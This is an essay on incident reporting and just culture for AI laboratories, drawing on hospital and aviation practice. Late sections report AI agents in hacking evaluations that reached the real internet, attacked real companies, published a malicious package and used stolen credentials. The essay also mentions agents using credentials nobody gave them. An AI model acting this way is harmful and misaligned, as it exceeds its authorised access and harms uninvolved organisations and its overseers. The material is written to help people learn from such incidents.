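Hospitals have had reporting systems for decades, but these systems miss most of the harm to patients. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a January 2012 report by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, used a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Physicians had reviewed the patients' records and identified events that harmed them in October 2008. Investigators then asked 189 hospitals whether their staff had reported those events. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only about 14% of the events.

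The investigators asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the events. For 62% of all the events, administrators thought staff had not considered what happened reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. These figures are rough because administrators can only guess what staff were thinking. But they suggest that a promise of immunity would have left much of the problem unsolved, because it would not lead staff to report events they didn't think of as reportable.

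Staff surveys have found other barriers to reporting. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). Both groups most often cited a lack of feedback (58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses). Effort was also a barrier. Nearly all the doctors knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% knew how to get a form.

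The complaint about feedback seems justified. Of the 40 events in the Inspector General's sample that staff reported, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after 5. A nurse who files three reports and hears nothing may reasonably stop reporting and spend the time on her patients.

Fear of legal consequences can also discourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured what physicians thought they would do, so the actual effect may be smaller.

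Even a close copy of the ASRS can fail. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A major reason may be that railway workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas any pilot can write to the ASRS whatever her airline thinks of it.

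The effort of reporting a flaw in AI is an obstacle particularly for outsiders. Developers often have separate inboxes for different kinds of problems, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to file the same report with each company. Many people post the flaw on social media instead.

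### Can software do the reporting?

AI laboratories record far more of what happens than hospitals do, but they may still need people to report problems that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which let customers use AI models over the internet. People had reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were faults in commercial services, where customers complain quickly when something breaks. The share could be quite different for agents in a test environment, which have no customers.

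Monitors are likely to miss some problems because somebody has to decide what they look for, and nobody can include a problem they haven't thought of. At OpenAI, a team of people was the first to notice the agents' message board. People can also report things that are never logged, such as that the only engineer who understands the firewall has resigned, or that the team has stopped reading its alerts because there are too many.

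Better monitors will probably find a growing share of technical faults. They may also increase the need for human judgement for a while because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, large numbers of alerts give staff more to check.

### Designing a system for AI laboratories

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a system by seven choices its designers must make. The right-hand column below applies their framework to a confidential system for AI laboratories. Wei and Heim do not recommend this combination of choices themselves.

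| Dimension | Options | A choice for AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Staff, companies, users, victims, outside experts, regulators, other agencies | Staff, contractors and outside evaluators report to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
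| How far the danger had developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss, or actual harm | Everything short of serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with other organisations, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts to laboratories, then a public database without identities |

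The goal largely determines the rest of a reporting system's design. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages the candour that learning requires. Most industries run several systems. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, according to a longer version of Wei and Heim's study. A voluntary channel for AI would likewise operate alongside the mandatory reporting that some governments now require for the most serious incidents.

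#### Who would host it

The organization that hosts a reporting system needs enough technical skill to understand the reports and should have no power to punish the people who send them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to filling the role NASA has in aviation reporting, because it employs AI specialists and does not regulate the industry. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would create a voluntary reporting system at NIST or explore creating one.

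In October 2026, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents to the government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That may work for urgent warnings from companies, but an engineer who wants to admit a mistake is less likely to confide in a department that buys AI from her employer.

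An industry body could also host the system. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) already deals with information sharing, and it warns that overly broad mandatory reporting rules could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It is right to worry about that, but its members are AI developers, who also have an interest in keeping the rules narrow. Their membership would also make the Forum's independence from the laboratories hard to establish.

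A national host would receive reports of only some AI incidents. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for countries to share reports of AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The proposal has no timetable.

#### Who may report

Individuals should be able to report without their employer's permission. A company knows more about an incident as a whole, but its report passes through managers and lawyers, who may remove the awkward parts. Workers can also be excluded when access depends on their employer, as in the railway system, which they can use only if their employer has joined.

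Outsiders should be able to report too. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and breached companies as well as from AI firms. A reporting system open only to laboratory staff would have missed some of these incidents.

#### What is in scope

Reporting systems should include near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported events caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A system limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of these reports.

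The host should also publish a list of examples, since the largest group of unreported hospital events were those that staff did not think of as reportable. The list might include an agent using credentials that nobody gave it, a monitor that turned out to be switched off, and a test result that the team later found to be wrong. It should end with "anything else that worried you" to cover events that the examples miss.

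A published description of a security flaw can help an attacker, so the host could send reports of such flaws to the affected organisation first and publish them only after a fix.

Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model will transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete hard and guard the details of their models. Some of the FAA's other programmes rely on labour unions to represent staff, and the AI industry has almost none. Wei and Heim also did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits, so their framework is most helpful for choosing between designs once someone has decided to build a system.

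### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed attempt so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on August 4, 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way to learn from incidents and near misses without assigning blame, with no single company controlling its governance.

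Members would have to report when an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. They would also have to report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), so a laboratory would still have to report an incident if its agent mistook a real system for a simulation.

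A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and, within 72 hours, customers whose data might be exposed. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its fixes within 90 days. It would also preserve the agents' instructions, actions and credentials as evidence.

Under these rules, what OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's site in May would have been reportable as soon as OpenAI knew of it, perhaps weeks before the July attack. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, do not belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted.

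Critics have focused on the draft's lack of legal protection. A newsletter from the AI company TinyFish pointed out that regulators and injured parties would keep all their rights, so a lawyer suing a member could demand the records that SAFE had told it to preserve. The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway, as many already do when they share information about cyberattacks. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence that companies will take part, because they can easily support a reporting system before they have anything embarrassing to report.

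Opinions differ on how much the legal risk matters, and the answer may vary by company. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that incident reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, replied that a company that took part and acted on what it learned would have evidence of reasonable behavior.

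The comparison with aviation is also looser than SAFE's supporters suggest. An Nvidia executive likened the records of an agent's actions to a plane's flight recorder, but flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which the NTSB carries out in public and with names attached. The ASRS excludes accidents, relies on people's own accounts, and destroys the original reports. SAFE would combine the two approaches, collecting full evidence about serious incidents while promising confidentiality.

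Immunity on the ASRS's terms would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was much closer to an accident than to a near miss. It is not obvious that it should have, since another company was harmed. The case for protection is stronger for near misses, where nobody has a claim to compensation and the reporter could easily have kept quiet. Aviation is still working on how to protect safety reports. In October 2026, the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

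### The minimum for an internal channel

A laboratory or university group can set up its own reporting channel in about a week, without waiting for a national system. The channel has four parts.

A confidential reporting system needs a short form, and four questions are enough: what happened, what could have happened, what prevented it, and how to reach the reporter. Anyone should be able to find the form in under a minute and finish it in five. The form should list what cannot stay confidential, such as a crime, and include an instruction to call the person on duty if an AI agent has escaped containment and is still running.

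Every reporter should get a dated acknowledgement within a working day, naming the person handling the report. Like NASA's stamped strip, the acknowledgement proves that the reporter came forward, which could protect her if someone later accuses her of hiding the problem.

Whoever receives the reports must be outside the reporter's line of management and have no stake in the project. In a large company, this could be a small safety office that reports to the board. In a university, a supervisor often controls a doctoral student's funding, authorship and references, so the receiver should come from another research group. The receiver may phone the reporter, but removes names and identifying details before showing the report to anyone else.

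Finally, the receiver should tell the reporter what came of her report, within two weeks if possible. If nothing will change, the receiver should explain why and give her a chance to disagree. The receiver can also send everyone a short monthly summary of reports and the changes that followed, with identities removed. NASA has published a newsletter of this kind since 1979, and readers now open it more than 1.5 million times a year.

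## Fair treatment of people who make or report mistakes

A confidential channel protects a person only while nobody knows who she is, but people often already know. If a researcher launched the test that went wrong, her name is in the log. How much she tells her colleagues will depend on how she expects them to treat her.

A just culture policy should reassure a person involved in an incident, but someone still has to decide whether that person's conduct was an honest mistake or something worse. Safety managers in aviation and healthcare mostly use two methods to decide this, one from David Marx and one from James Reason.

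### Three kinds of conduct

David Marx is an engineer and lawyer who worked on aviation safety before he turned to hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he sorted conduct into human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a guide for hospitals, pairs each kind with a response.

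- *Human error* is an unintended slip, lapse or mistake, such as swapping two digits in a drug dose. Managers should console the person and redesign the work so that the error is harder to make.
- *At-risk behaviour* is a choice whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly believes to be small or justified. A nurse might stop checking wristbands because she knows her patients. Managers should coach her and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
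- *Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, such as operating on a patient while drunk. Managers should discipline the person.

Breaking a rule on purpose is not always reckless. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) describes a hospital worker who took a patient's blood and was supposed to label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoyed the patient, so the worker switched them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station, where she picked up someone else's tube by mistake. The patient later had a bad reaction to a transfusion. The worker knew the rule, but she was trying to be kind and saw no serious danger in breaking it.

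Knowing violations of company policy are common. One American airline found them in more than half of its maintenance mishaps. If an employer punished every violation, staff who had broken a rule would soon stop reporting mishaps.

Marx also wants managers to ignore the outcome of an error when deciding whether to discipline someone. He described a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss those who scored above 55. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. A nurse who made an error while drunk could therefore keep her job if the patient was unharmed, while a careful nurse could lose his over a single fatal slip.

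### Reason's decision steps

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, offered a sequence of questions, which managers apply separately to each unsafe act in an incident.

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage, and probably a matter for the police.
2. Had she taken alcohol or drugs? Reason treats this as serious, but less so if she was taking something for a medical condition.
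3. Did she knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, she may have been reckless. If it was not, the fault lies more with the system.
4. Would a competent peer have done the same? If so, she is probably blameless. If not, managers should ask whether poor training or inexperience explains the error before they consider negligence.
5. Does she have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not make this error more blameworthy, but she may need training or a different job.

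The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. Managers ask whether someone else with similar qualifications and experience would probably have acted differently in the person's place, given how events looked at the time. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of error.

Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless. He presented this figure as a matter of experience, and it depends on who judges the acts.

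Peers who already know about the accident may overestimate how careful they would have been. A laboratory can partly avoid this by giving three colleagues the same instructions and screen, without telling them what happened, and watching what they do. It is harder to correct for a bad habit that the whole team shares. The colleagues will make the same mistake, which excuses the person being judged, so the most careless teams can get the most lenient verdicts. Excusing the individual may be fair, but only if someone then deals with the habit.

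### One mistake, four versions

Suppose a researcher starts an evaluation of an AI agent with the internet connection on when it should have been off. Under both methods, her treatment depends on facts that won't be in the network log.

| What happened | Kind of conduct, and response | Result of the decision steps |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were to use "the standard network profile". Two profiles had that name, and she chose the wrong one. | Human error. Console her and rename the profiles. | She broke no rule that she knew of, and colleagues make the same choice. She is blameless. |
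| She skipped a required check of the connection. It took 40 minutes, and the whole team skipped it for short runs. | At-risk behaviour. Coach the team and make the check faster. | She knowingly broke a procedure, but it was barely workable. The system is mostly at fault. |
| The head of security had banned internet access for this model and explained why. She understood the danger and switched the connection on anyway to meet a deadline. | Recklessness. Discipline her. | She knowingly broke a clear and workable rule. She was probably reckless. |
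| She chose the wrong profile by accident, later saw that the agent had been online, and deleted the log to hide it. | Human error at the launch, then deliberate concealment. Discipline her for the deletion only. | The launch is blameless. She intended both the deletion and its result. |

The methods can disagree. If the check in the second version had taken one minute, Reason's questions would suggest that she was reckless, because the procedure was a good one. Under Marx's categories, skipping it would still count as at-risk behaviour if she honestly thought it was pointless. Coaching seems the better place to start when a whole team has skipped the step, because disciplining one person out of twelve for what all of them did mostly punishes her for being unlucky.

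Small changes to the third version matter too. If she read the ban but thought it covered only long runs, she misjudged the risk but was not reckless. People are more likely to misread a ban when nobody has told them the reason for it.

In the fourth version, managers should first check whether she was hiding something, since some teams delete old logs every Friday to save space. If she was, the penalty should be heavy, because she deprived everyone else of the warning. But a heavy penalty deters concealment only if confessing is clearly better for her. If the laboratory would have dismissed her for choosing the wrong profile, she had little to lose by deleting the log.

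The verdicts also depend on what she knew, and she may be the only person who can say what that was. If she would lose her job for knowing about the ban, she has a good reason to say that she never saw the message. Marx raised the same problem with the hospital worker. If she had expected punishment for breaking the rule, she might have claimed that she labelled every tube at the bedside, and the hospital would never have found out how the mistake happened.

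### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University in Sweden, objected in *Just culture* (2008) that advice of this kind concentrates on where the line between acceptable and culpable acts is and neglects who gets to draw it. He argued that people decide afterwards that an act was culpable, rather than discovering blame as a property of the act. Someone with other interests or another profession might describe the same act differently.

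He went through several of Reason's questions to show how much judgement they require. Proving intent is difficult, and someone has to choose what counts as proof. Anyone who calls a departure from procedure a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong, though people often have to adapt rules to get the work done. Training that looks deficient to one expert may be normal for the industry.

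Dekker's main example is a British heart surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors saw a crime, but Dekker pointed out that the deaths could also be seen as a problem with how the country admits foreign surgeons, how hospitals check surgeons' skills, or how this hospital was staffed, since the surgeon testified that medical students assisted him instead of regular junior doctors. Each description leads to a different remedy, and a conviction would have fixed none of these problems.

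In an AI laboratory, the manager who set the deadline may also decide whether the 40-minute check was workable, and he has an interest in finding that it was. It would be fairer to give the decision to a small panel that includes the researcher's peers but not her managers, and to let her appeal.

Dekker is right that someone has to decide how a definition applies in each case, but definitions can still be useful. Courts regularly decide what counts as reasonable care, and although they sometimes disagree, people can usually predict the result well enough to act on it. A researcher considering whether to admit a mistake needs to predict how she will be judged more than she needs a philosophically secure concept of blame.

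In later work, including the third edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker developed a *restorative* approach, in which people ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. A retributive inquiry instead starts from which rule someone broke and what the penalty should be. Under the restorative approach, the researcher's obligations might include explaining the mistake to the owner of the server that the agent reached and helping to build a launch tool that blocks the wrong profile. Her manager might be obliged to give the team a realistic deadline.

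Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in the Liverpool area, has used Dekker's ideas since 2016. Its partner Northumbria University (2020) reported that disciplinary investigations had fallen by 85% and suspensions by 95%, even though the workforce had grown by 135%. In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, De Boer and colleagues (2019) estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

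These figures show that an employer can discipline far fewer people, but they provide little evidence about patients' safety. According to MiP's *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, the goal of the original pilot was to reduce investigations and suspensions, so managers could succeed by opening fewer cases. The university and the trust jointly sell courses on the method, and Dekker and the trust's Amanda Oates helped write the economic study. NHS England (2021) noted that the change was incomplete and that some parts of the trust had adopted it more than others.

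### Objections to blamelessness

Some people are bad at their jobs. A professional college had found that the surgeon in Dekker's example managed seven cases incompetently. Even if the hospital's staffing was partly to blame, someone needed to stop him operating to protect his next patient. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two prominent advocates of patient safety, made a related argument in 2009 in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*. They accepted that hospitals should not punish innocent slips, but thought that doctors who kept ignoring sensible rules, such as those on hand cleaning, should face penalties, including a week's suspension from patient care.

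An employer can take someone off dangerous work without treating it as a punishment, and can judge her competence separately from any one incident. It should not judge competence by counting reports, because the person who reports the most mistakes may be the most honest. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says that repeated errors can come from the task as well as from the person. If everyone who uses a launch tool keeps making the same mistake, the employer should replace the tool.

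Malice is harder to deal with than honest mistakes. In 2024, a programmer discovered that a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers, had inserted a back door after more than two years of helpful work. A review that assumed everyone had good intentions would have missed the main cause. AI laboratories also have to worry about spies and saboteurs.

Neither Marx nor Reason would protect a saboteur, but investigators may not know at the start that they are dealing with one. They can preserve the evidence in case the act was deliberate, and hand the case to a separate security inquiry if they find signs of intent. They should tell staff beforehand that this can happen, so that staff don't see the first handover as a broken promise.

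I think the objection about senior people is the most serious for AI companies.

When reviewers blame only "the process", they can hide the fact that a director cut the process to save time. Staff notice when the engineer involved gets coaching and the review doesn't mention the director.

A blameless review can still record decisions by role, for example that the head of research approved a restart while a known gap remained open. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, expanded Reason's steps to cover managers, and the Global Aviation Information Network reproduced his version. In it, if a whole workforce routinely breaks a rule, managers and supervisors also need coaching because they condoned it. If one worker is reckless, managers also have to explain how they hired him and why he stayed.

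Another argument is that the threat of punishment makes people more careful. Marx quotes the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, according to which the threat gives people an extra reason to think before they act. Dekker replies that it mostly deters them from reporting, and cites a 50% drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. Both effects are plausible. The threat can influence whether someone chooses to run a check, but it can do little to stop them from accidentally picking the wrong one of two profiles with the same name.

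Employers can avoid part of this dispute by holding people to account for what they do after a mistake. Staff would have to report it promptly, describe it truthfully, and finish their assigned repairs by an agreed date. Managers would have the same duties and would also have to pay for the repairs. Anyone who failed in these duties could face consequences, even if the original mistake was innocent. The approach works less well after serious recklessness, when a truthful report and a prompt repair may not be enough.

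### Better-led units with more recorded errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, expected well-run hospital units to make fewer medication errors. She surveyed staff in eight units at two teaching hospitals about their teamwork and their nurse managers, then compared their answers with six months of data on errors, which investigators had collected by reviewing patients' charts and talking to staff. She published the results in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996).

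The highest rate of recorded errors in any unit was about ten times the lowest. Units with better ratings for leadership and working relationships tended to have more recorded errors, the reverse of what she expected.

One explanation was that these units were more open about their errors. To test this, a research assistant who had not seen the error rates or the survey results observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in some units discussed mistakes as a normal part of difficult work, while those in others expected blame and kept quiet. His impressions of each unit's openness closely matched its recorded error rate.

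The study covered only eight units and couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators found. It also didn't show that openness made patients safer. But it gives a good reason not to rank teams by their number of reports. If one evaluation team at a laboratory reports twelve near misses in a year and another reports none, the director should probably visit the second team first.

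Edmondson went on to study *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise doubts without being punished or humiliated. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at an American manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss their mistakes, and the people who received their work rated teams that did so more highly. The study covered only one company, and because it looked at teams at one point in time, success may also have made people feel safe.

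For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses and respiratory therapists did. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. This study was also a survey, so it does not prove that leaders will close the gap by changing their behaviour.

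### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who raise concerns or share information may fear for their jobs even if they have made no mistake. A dispute over this fear became public at OpenAI in October 2026. On October 1, news broke that the company had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

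The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, denying that they had mishandled information. OpenAI defended its decision the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give more specific reasons.

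Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator that had examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

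In their letter, the three researchers also wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been integral to the job until the week before (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, who had approved the contacts, and how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same. A company may have good reasons to withhold some of this, including the privacy of the people involved. It also has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and an evaluator's access depends partly on that control.

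If the employees who stay can't tell what their three former colleagues did wrong, they can't tell which conversations are still safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. Employees could become this cautious even if the company's account is entirely correct. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but few employees will want to go to court to find out whether theirs is covered.

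### What leaders can do

Leaders can start by reporting their own errors. A research director might open a monthly meeting by describing how she approved a test without reading the network plan, and what she has changed since. The example should be recent and a little embarrassing, because staff will know that admitting a mistake from graduate school poses no risk to her.

Whoever receives a report should thank the reporter the same day, before asking any questions about fault. Reason summarises the psychological research as showing that rewards change behaviour best when they come soon after it, while delayed punishment mostly causes resentment. Thanking someone takes little effort, but it won't make up for a poor performance review six months later, so managers should treat prompt reporting as good work when they write reviews.

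The employer should publish its policy before anyone needs it. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident. The rare exceptions were for risks that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have taken. Reason notes that reports more than tripled between 1990, when the system began, and 1995. Reports to a new system would probably have increased even without the promise, but it is still a useful model for AI laboratories because the employer made it.

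Worked examples make a policy easier to trust. *Just Culture*, published by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, includes decision charts with cases from imaginary aviation companies. A laboratory could publish the four versions of the network mistake, with its verdict on each. It should add cases about sharing information, such as what a researcher may tell an outside evaluator, who can approve it, and what to do if the answer is unclear and the evaluator is waiting.

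Staff who cause or witness an incident may also need help. Hospitals often call them *second victims*, a term that some patients' families dislike because it seems to compare the clinician's distress to the patient's injury. Affected staff may sleep badly, lose confidence or go over the event for months, and they make poor witnesses in that state.

A manager can offer the person a break from on-call duty, a colleague outside the inquiry to talk to, and a date by which she will know the outcome. Uncertainty can itself be a punishment. According to MiP, an official inquiry found that managers at Liverpool Community Health, another NHS organisation, had suspended staff for many months without telling them why. If a laboratory has to remove a researcher's access while it investigates, someone should tell her in person that day, explain why, and say when she can expect a decision.

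An anonymous survey can show whether efforts to treat people fairly are working, but leaders should interpret the results carefully. The National Academies reported that when the FAA's aviation safety office surveyed its employees in 2023, officials concluded that people felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. However, only 37% had responded, and employees who fear retribution may be the least likely to respond.

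## How a post-mortem finds causes

Staff who trust their employer will describe what they did, but no single account explains an incident. Each person saw only part of it and already knows how it ended when asked about it. A post-mortem combines their accounts with the records and tests the explanations people offer.

In a post-mortem, reviewers first preserve the evidence and build a timeline. They then ask what each person knew at the time, list the contributing factors, and test each factor by asking whether the outcome would have changed without it. Finally, they write the review and have someone else check it.

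Hospitals have long done a version of this in morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings where doctors discuss patients who died or suffered complications. These meetings can become a routine in which doctors avoid talking about mistakes. For *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2003), Edgar Pierluissi and colleagues sent observers to 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals. Only 37% of the internal medicine cases involved harm caused by medical care, compared with 72% of the surgery cases. When an error had caused harm, doctors in the internal medicine meetings discussed it as an error about half the time.

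John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers should be able to explain, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, and what they had assumed. He reasoned that an engineer's actions must have made sense to them at the time, and that reviewers need to find out why.

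Google's engineers decide in advance which events need a post-mortem. Their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) lists outages that users notice, any loss of data, and monitoring failures, which usually mean that someone found the problem manually. By these criteria, several events at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 needed a post-mortem.

### The Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found three incidents. In each, one of its Claude models was attempting a hacking exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model had to find a hidden piece of data in a made-up company's network. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

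- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after it recognised the company as real.

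A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had happened in January but came to light only in August.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) invoked a "blameless postmortem culture". The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. Within six weeks, it had changed its view of the models' role in the incidents.

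### Evidence and timeline

Evidence comes first because it disappears. Companies delete logs, engineers rebuild the machines, and people's memories adjust to what they have heard from colleagues. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommended three kinds of records for incidents involving AI agents:

- *Activity logs* cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. They include the instructions, outside information such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps.
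- *System details* include the exact version of the model, its settings, and a history of changes to its training and software. After a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
- *Tool records* show what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent did with it, how it got access, and what errors occurred.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed period, and for longer when an agent does risky work. They note that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. If the company had applied the same limit to its test logs, it would have deleted the record of the January incident months before anyone looked for it.

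Investigators also need at least one record that doesn't depend on the model's own words, such as a log of network traffic. A follow-up letter published by the office of US Representative Casar included a question about whether anyone had collected network logs from these tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had not answered that question when it was first asked in August.

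The search for evidence can miss relevant incidents. Anthropic used AI agents to search the July transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a group of runs with internet access, including the January incident. In its full report on September 9, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which an AI model reviewed 9.2 million more closely. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

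Reviewers should build the timeline from the logs before adding people's memories, and include what people saw as well as what the machines did. The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30, settled on its plan by about action 70, and published the package only around action 1,400. Someone could have intervened during the more than 1,300 actions between the plan and the publication, but nobody was watching the run as it happened.

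### What people knew at the time

Once the timeline exists, the warning signs on it look obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, *hindsight bias*, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People who did not know the outcome gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the knowledge still influenced their answers.

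Outcomes affect professionals' judgements too. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases. The researchers changed only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

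Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias but not eliminate it. They can ask each person for an account before showing anyone the full timeline, and reconstruct what was on the screen when someone made a decision. It also helps to write down how the same decision could have turned out well. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that people showed less hindsight bias when they had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

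Anthropic did this fairly well for one training decision. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained partly on tasks that reward a model for giving up when something legitimately blocks it. Early evidence suggested those tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake, but it described what it knew at the time in enough detail to show why the choice seemed reasonable.

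It was less thorough about the open internet connection, which it attributed to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. A full post-mortem would establish what each side believed, who had last checked the network, and whether each thought checking was the other's job. Without those details, "misunderstanding" is not much more useful than "human error". Investigators often stop at human error because it sounds like a cause, but they still have to explain why a competent person made that error that day. AI laboratories can also stop too early, by concluding that "the model was misaligned".

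### Why there is rarely one root cause

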